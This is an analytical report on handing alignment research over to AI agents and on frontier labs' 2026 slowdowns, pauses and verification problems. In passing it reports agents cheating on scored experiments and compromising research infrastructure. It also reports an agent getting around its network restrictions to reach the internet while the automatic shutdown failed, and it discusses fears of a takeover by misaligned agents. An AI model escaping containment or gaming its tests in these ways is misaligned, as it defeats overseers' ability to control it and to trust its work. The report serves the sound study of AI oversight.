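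Even if every study is sound, a lab can misjudge the risk when it combines them. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and ten studies find nothing. Each study would always clear a safe model but would miss a hidden goal half the time. If their errors are unrelated, all ten would miss a hidden goal about once in 1,000 cases, so the remaining risk is about 0.1 percent. If all ten depend on one assumption and fail together, they provide no more evidence than one study, and the remaining risk is 33 percent. Studies run by copies of one model are likely to share assumptions because the copies have the same training and habits.

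Carlsmith's essay, written a year earlier, contains the best answer to this argument. He proposes that labs first automate the research they can test, then use that research to improve their methods for checking the rest. For example, physicists who don't know string theory well could try to reproduce recent results in the field with the help of an AI that had not seen those results in training. Researchers could also plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. An agent only has to match the best human researchers to be useful, which makes its work easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

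Carlsmith also points out that people judge the source of a piece of work as well as the work itself. A lab can judge AI agents this way by training them on easy problems, testing them on harder ones that people can still check, and using the results to predict how they will do on problems that people can't check.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of proposal leaves the last step unverified. Good results on checkable problems are evidence about uncheckable ones only if agents behave the same way on both, which nobody can test directly. They add that existing methods for breaking a hard judgment into easier ones, such as debates between AI systems, provide no way to combine correlated pieces of evidence into an overall judgment.

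Leike answers that people will understand what a human-level researcher is doing, because alignment research is their own field. He told 80,000 Hours that evaluating work is easier than producing it, in alignment research as in many other tasks. The April experiment supports both sides. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, but they failed to foresee any of the ways the agents cheated. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike acknowledges that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear standards.

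A reader commenting on that essay gave another reason for caution. Science corrects itself partly because independent groups make different mistakes and criticize each other, and a field staffed by copies of one model would lose this protection. Labs can preserve some of it by using models from several developers and keeping some human teams that start from different assumptions.

Both sides consider measurable work the safest to automate, but they disagree about how far success there should increase trust in agents' judgment elsewhere. The experiments so far can't settle this because they tested only tasks that could be scored. They justify giving agents a large part of such tasks now, but not relying on an AI-written assessment of whether the next model is safe. Refusing to automate any safety research would also be risky at a lab whose capabilities research is speeding up.

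### A handover in stages

A lab could combine these proposals into four stages and go through them separately for each kind of work:

| Stage | Agents | People | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scored problems | Correct known failures and attack monitors | Choose problems and keep some tests hidden | Gains hold on hidden tests and on a production model |
| 2. Open experiments | Design experiments and interpret the results | Set the questions and repeat important results | Agents reach sound conclusions on finished projects they haven't seen, and reviewers find planted errors |
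| 3. Methods of checking | Develop ways to judge work that people find hard to judge | Supply cases with known answers | With these methods, non-experts reach the experts' answers in several fields |
| 4. Judgments with no test | Draft safety assessments and suggest priorities | Form their own view first, then decide | No accepted standard yet |

Labs can start the first stage and some of the third now. In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, agents failed to produce good papers from open questions, which suggests that they aren't ready to complete the second stage.

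A hidden test stays useful only while agents can't learn from it. If a lab keeps picking the method with the best hidden score, the hidden test becomes another target. The lab therefore needs new tests for important decisions and people who control access to them.

Planted errors give a rough measure of how well reviewers catch mistakes. If a lab plants 59 errors and the reviewers catch them all, the lab can be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 95 percent of errors of that kind. This doesn't show that they would catch other kinds, so some of the planted errors should copy mistakes that agents have made.

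A model's good behavior in a limited role is weak evidence that it will behave well with more autonomy. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd says that a model's apparent alignment as a chatbot shows very little about how it would behave when working much more independently. A lab should therefore extend autonomy in small steps, for example by approving each project instead of each experiment, and test the agents under the new conditions at each step.

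People should keep deciding which failures matter, how to measure them and which tests stay hidden, because these decisions determine what counts as success. They should also decide when agents get more autonomy and whether to train or release the next model. Agents can advise on all of these decisions. But if agents both set the tests and decided what passing them allowed, nobody else would be in a position to notice a mistake the agents shared.

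Carlsmith notes that people can stay involved without holding up every experiment. Agents could keep working while people evaluate the results and step in only when they find a problem. This works much better for research that can be reversed than for training data, which the lab should check before a model learns from it.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers going further, to *full deference*, in which AI does nearly all the work of building aligned successors and also makes the strategic decisions. The argument for it is that labs may fall behind if they wait for human judgment. Redwood thinks full deference is hugely risky but probably the best option for a lab that is in a great hurry and can't gain more time.

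It recommends deferring only to AI slightly above the minimum ability required, and at first no more capable than the best human experts, because more capable systems are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. Redwood roughly estimates that, given a good start, such systems would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. However, a good start requires agents that already do sound, honest work where nobody can check it, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt a lab could establish that they do.

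### Signs of trouble

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that a handover might seem fine at first and make people complacent. A lab can watch for several signs that it is going wrong:

- **Visible scores rise much faster than hidden ones.** If a new method gains 20 points on the benchmarks agents can see and 15 on the hidden one, most of the improvement is probably real. If it gains 25 and 3, the agents are probably exploiting the benchmarks.
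- **Methods stop working outside the experiment.** Repeated failures on production models, like the one in April, would mean that agents are solving the test setup instead of the safety problem.
- **Reviewers find fewer planted errors.** The agents' work may have become too complex, or the reviewers may have too little time.
- **The research narrows.** In the August study, 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. That did no visible harm there, but it could leave a lab with many results that all fail for the same reason.
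- **People can't explain what they approve.** A lab can ask the person who signed off on a result to say what would prove it wrong.
- **Unscored problems pile up.** A lab may report fast progress on safety because agents are solving the measurable problems, while nobody works on the others.

A lab should decide in advance what it will do when one of these signs appears. The simplest rule is to return that kind of work to the previous stage and recheck everything agents have done since the last test they clearly passed. If any of that work has gone into a model's training, the lab should also stop using that model for safety research until it retests the model.

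## Slowing down or pausing in practice

Frontier labs slowed parts of their own work at least three times in the second half of 2026. OpenAI did so in July and again in September, each time after agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. In the fall, Anthropic postponed training its next model. Anthropic had written in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It also has to specify which activity stops, because a lab that promises only to "pause training" could stop pretraining and carry on with reinforcement learning. Someone also has to decide how to use the freed chips and staff, since they could easily speed up other work.

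| | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest run for longer | Training, testing and other work with tools, for the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks |
| Trigger | The attack on Hugging Face | An agent that reached the internet | No incident |
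| What would lift it | Stronger security and monitoring, more evidence of alignment | A confirmed fix and further attempts to break the system | Enough progress on security and alignment |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Use of freed resources | Safety tests at first, then other models | Safety and security work | Staff moved to alignment and security |

Each company set its own conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them.

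### OpenAI's slowdown in July and August

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments. It restored the service with heavy restrictions, then reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks it did no reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while OpenAI used smaller runs to test its safeguards and collect evidence that the models behaved as intended.

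On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to the company's most secure environments because early evidence suggested that it might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Many Astra workloads had to wait until staff moved them to the secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. Axios called this possibly the first time a frontier lab had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

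The July pause was a response to an accident. The August restrictions followed from a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance, so the company could act before Astra had done any harm.

### Where Astra's compute went

In the week after August 7, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. OpenAI gave no absolute amounts, but these three figures are enough to work out the shares. If Astra had a fraction *a* of the compute before the restrictions, then

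0.172 × (1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*

and *a* is about 0.25. Out of every 100 units:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

The total therefore fell by only about 2 percent. The figures cover one week of reinforcement learning and start from a level that the July restrictions had already lowered, so they don't measure the full effect of the slowdown.

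The restrictions worked as a security measure, since OpenAI quickly cut its use of Astra, a dangerous model, by three-fifths. How much they slowed research depends on how much experiments on other models contributed to frontier progress. If a unit of compute on another model contributed as much as a unit on Astra, useful compute fell by 2 percent. If it contributed half as much, the fall was 14 percent, and if it contributed nothing, 59 percent. Many findings from smaller models carry over to larger ones, so the true figure is probably well below 59 percent.

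The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says the data measure what a restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. A company that resented the restriction would probably look harder for ways around it.

### The held run and the second pause

OpenAI restarted its large run on August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began on July 20, it lasted 39 days. At the start of September, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

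By then it had encouraging test results. In a simulated version of the hacking test that led to the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack off-limits systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

On September 20, 23 days after the restart, an agent got around its network restrictions during an offline search exercise. It reached an outside chatbot, tried a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

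OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models, a pause broad enough to include the restarted run. It presumably lifted the pause by November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company says the pause hurt it competitively.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. The first pause was long enough for OpenAI to repair the weaknesses it knew about, but not to find the one that led to the second pause. A lab could reduce the risk of missing a weakness by having outside testers try to break the repaired system before training resumes, and by letting them delay the restart.

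### Redirecting resources instead of stopping

Fist and colleagues, of the American think tank Institute for Progress, would not leave resources idle. Under their threshold proposal, a company that passed the threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to one of two goals:

- **Spreading existing AI.** The company could run more models for customers, or develop applications like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.
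- **Making further automation safer.** It could work on the safety of the models themselves, or on society's defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

AI paced this way could still improve much faster than it does today. Fist and colleagues want the government to prepare early, because they fear that public anger after a serious incident would otherwise lead to cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centers.

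OpenAI's August figures support part of this proposal. When the company restricted Astra, researchers found other uses for the compute within a week, so a lab can evidently redirect chips quickly. But the chips went to reinforcement learning on other models, which can also advance capabilities. A redirection rule would therefore have to specify where the resources should go as well as where they should come from.

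Redirection costs a lab less than stopping, because the lab can still earn money from its chips. A lab can therefore probably keep it up for longer. But redirection is also easier to undo and harder to check, since a cluster that serves customers today can train a model tomorrow, and from the outside the chips would look busy in both cases. The revenue also pays for more chips, which could make the jump after the restrictions end even larger. The government could deal with this by also limiting the size of the first training run after they end.

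Staff matter as much as chips. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities research. Safety research seems to be short of people and ideas, so these moves may help it more than extra compute would.

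### Amodei's call and the responses

Support for a slowdown was growing inside the labs before their leaders endorsed one. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the lab employees who signed the July letter on pacing included senior executives. On September 9, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that labs were racing to build systems they might not be able to control.

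Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, not that they should halt training.

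Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because researchers could learn little about dangerous behavior from the weaker models of the time. Today's models can act, deceive and cheat, so researchers can study such behavior directly. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets others watch Anthropic but doesn't slow it down. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments. Amodei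 compares a possible international speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles, and considers it barely achievable.

Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and that xAI's Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. None of these endorsements included a number or a date. In July, Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body that would test frontier models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

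President Trump opposed the idea. According to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, he told reporters that critics were raising "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins". The article also quotes an analyst, Carolina Milanesi, who saw a commercial motive in the essay because Anthropic was about to sell shares and investors would be paying partly for its reputation for safety. That motive is a good reason to judge the labs by what they stop doing. On the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own stock-market listing because of safety concerns.

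On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He also favors blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety improvements. He prefers this to capping compute, but he proposes no values for the thresholds.

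Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards at each threshold, and common standards so that careful companies do not lose out to faster ones.

### Why one lab's pause achieves less

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei writes that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These short leads limit how much time a pause can gain.

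Suppose the leading lab would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months, its closest American rival in 14 and the best Chinese developer in 20. If only the leader pauses for six months, its rival gets there first, in month 14, and the pause delays the capability by only two months. If all the American labs pause for six months, the delay is the full six. If they pause for ten, the Chinese developer gets there first, in month 20, and the delay is only eight.

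The example assumes that followers work at the same speed whatever the leader does. If they partly learn by copying the leader's models, a pause by the leader would slow them too. Fist and colleagues want the government to help labs prevent this copying and to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei also wants stricter chip controls, along with limits on China's remote use of data centers. Measures that widen the American lead would allow a longer joint pause, if the labs used the extra time to slow down. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, again argues that the American lead is larger than this objection assumes.

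In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily stop if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. A single lab could pause immediately, but in Anthropic's view this would mostly change which lab was ahead and would not start the wider public deliberation that is missing.

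When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic did not follow. It said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's later delay did not depend on a rival matching it, so it went further than the company's conditions required.

### Anthropic's delay and the waiting period

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and may postpone it again. It also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, when a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. The wait doesn't apply to safety work.

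Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. Since a false statement there would carry legal risk, Tech Trenches believes the company did delay something. But Anthropic released two new models in November, so the delay had not yet reduced what it sold.

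The length of the waiting period has also drawn criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add at most 84 days.

However, a fixed waiting period slows a lab more as its development cycle gets shorter. The table shows how much longer each generation would take if the lab could make no progress on the next model during the wait:

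| Normal time per generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4% longer | 16% longer | 25% longer |
| 3 months | 16% longer | 67% longer | Twice as long |
| 1 month | 47% longer | Three times as long | Four times as long |

These are upper limits, because the lab could continue its research with the older model. The waiting period would therefore slow research only slightly at today's pace but could restrain an intelligence explosion, as Amodei intends. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The proposed 60 to 90 days would also leave time for a serious round of safety tests, while 14 days would not.

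Anthropic's exemption for safety work could weaken the rule. Much research improves both safety and capabilities, and Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work.

### Checking that others have slowed down

Anthropic considers it much harder to detect violations of an AI pause than of other arms control agreements, and harder still to verify that everyone has complied. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and chips have many other uses. A developer that secretly continued could also take the lead while others paused. The treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows that countries can verify arms control agreements, but they took decades to build the necessary systems and trust.

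OpenAI's August figures illustrate the problem. An inspector who measured only total compute would have seen a 2 percent fall and might have concluded that OpenAI had changed nothing. To confirm the restrictions on Astra, the inspector would have had to know which model each job used. Different kinds of access allow different checks:

| What an inspector can see | What this can confirm | What it can miss |
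|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and data centers | Roughly how much compute a developer has | What the chips are doing |
| A cluster's total activity | Whether the chips are idle | A switch from one model to another |
| Records of individual jobs | Which models the developer is training | Mislabeled jobs and chips outside the records |
| Staff, code and internal documents | What a training run is for | Work the developer keeps from the inspector |

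The evaluators in Amodei's plan would have the last two kinds of access. According to Infobae, they would get desks, badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of internal risk teams, and Anthropic could not remove findings just because they were unfavorable. Amodei regards this as the main way to verify any commitment to pacing. Zvi reports that the labs have since let evaluators in but without the full access promised, partly to protect the labs' intellectual property.

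Checks between countries are much less developed. Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry that would develop verification technology and build a fully verifiable data center. They also want intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's cooperation, and the United States and China to prepare verification measures together. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency, but neither country could use it to verify how the other is using its chips.

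At present, then, outsiders can verify a slowdown at a company that cooperates, but one country could not reliably verify a slowdown in another.

Imperfect verification could still support a short pause. If a developer could hide only 5 percent of the compute it needs for a three-month training run, the hidden run would take five years. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a hidden run that began one year into the pause would take 20 months, and one that began after two years would take less than seven months. A longer pause would therefore also have to limit research on algorithms, which is easier to hide because much of it needs less compute.

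### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Redirection is a good answer to the fear of lost benefits if a pause lasts months, but a weaker one if it lasts years, because discoveries that need better models would still be delayed.

Some critics are more worried about who would control the slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator but contains nothing about keeping officials with such power honest. He also expects today's leading labs to write rules that keep newcomers out, Freedom Bunker reports.

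Amodei's proposals answer part of this. The rules would apply only to frontier companies, which would still be liable for harm they caused even if they followed the rules, and states could impose stricter ones. But a smaller company that caught up with the frontier would face requirements that established labs had helped to design. An automatic waiting period would also give officials less room for abuse than a power to block individual models, though they would still have some discretion because Amodei wants an agency to be able to extend the wait.

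Competing labs that privately agree to slow down may break antitrust law. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that it is unclear whether enforcers would allow such an agreement. Amodei wants the government to permit them. A public rule with published limits would be safer than a broad exemption, because companies could also use private safety talks to agree on prices or products.

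A slowdown can also concentrate power inside the labs. Fist and colleagues warn that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses itself and those available to everyone else. Anthropic's hold on general releases could add to this gap if it keeps using the withheld models internally, because its 14-day rule restricts only capabilities research, and only briefly. A lab that considers a model too dangerous to release could avoid this by restricting its own use for as long as it withholds the model, with exceptions for safety tests and urgent defensive work.
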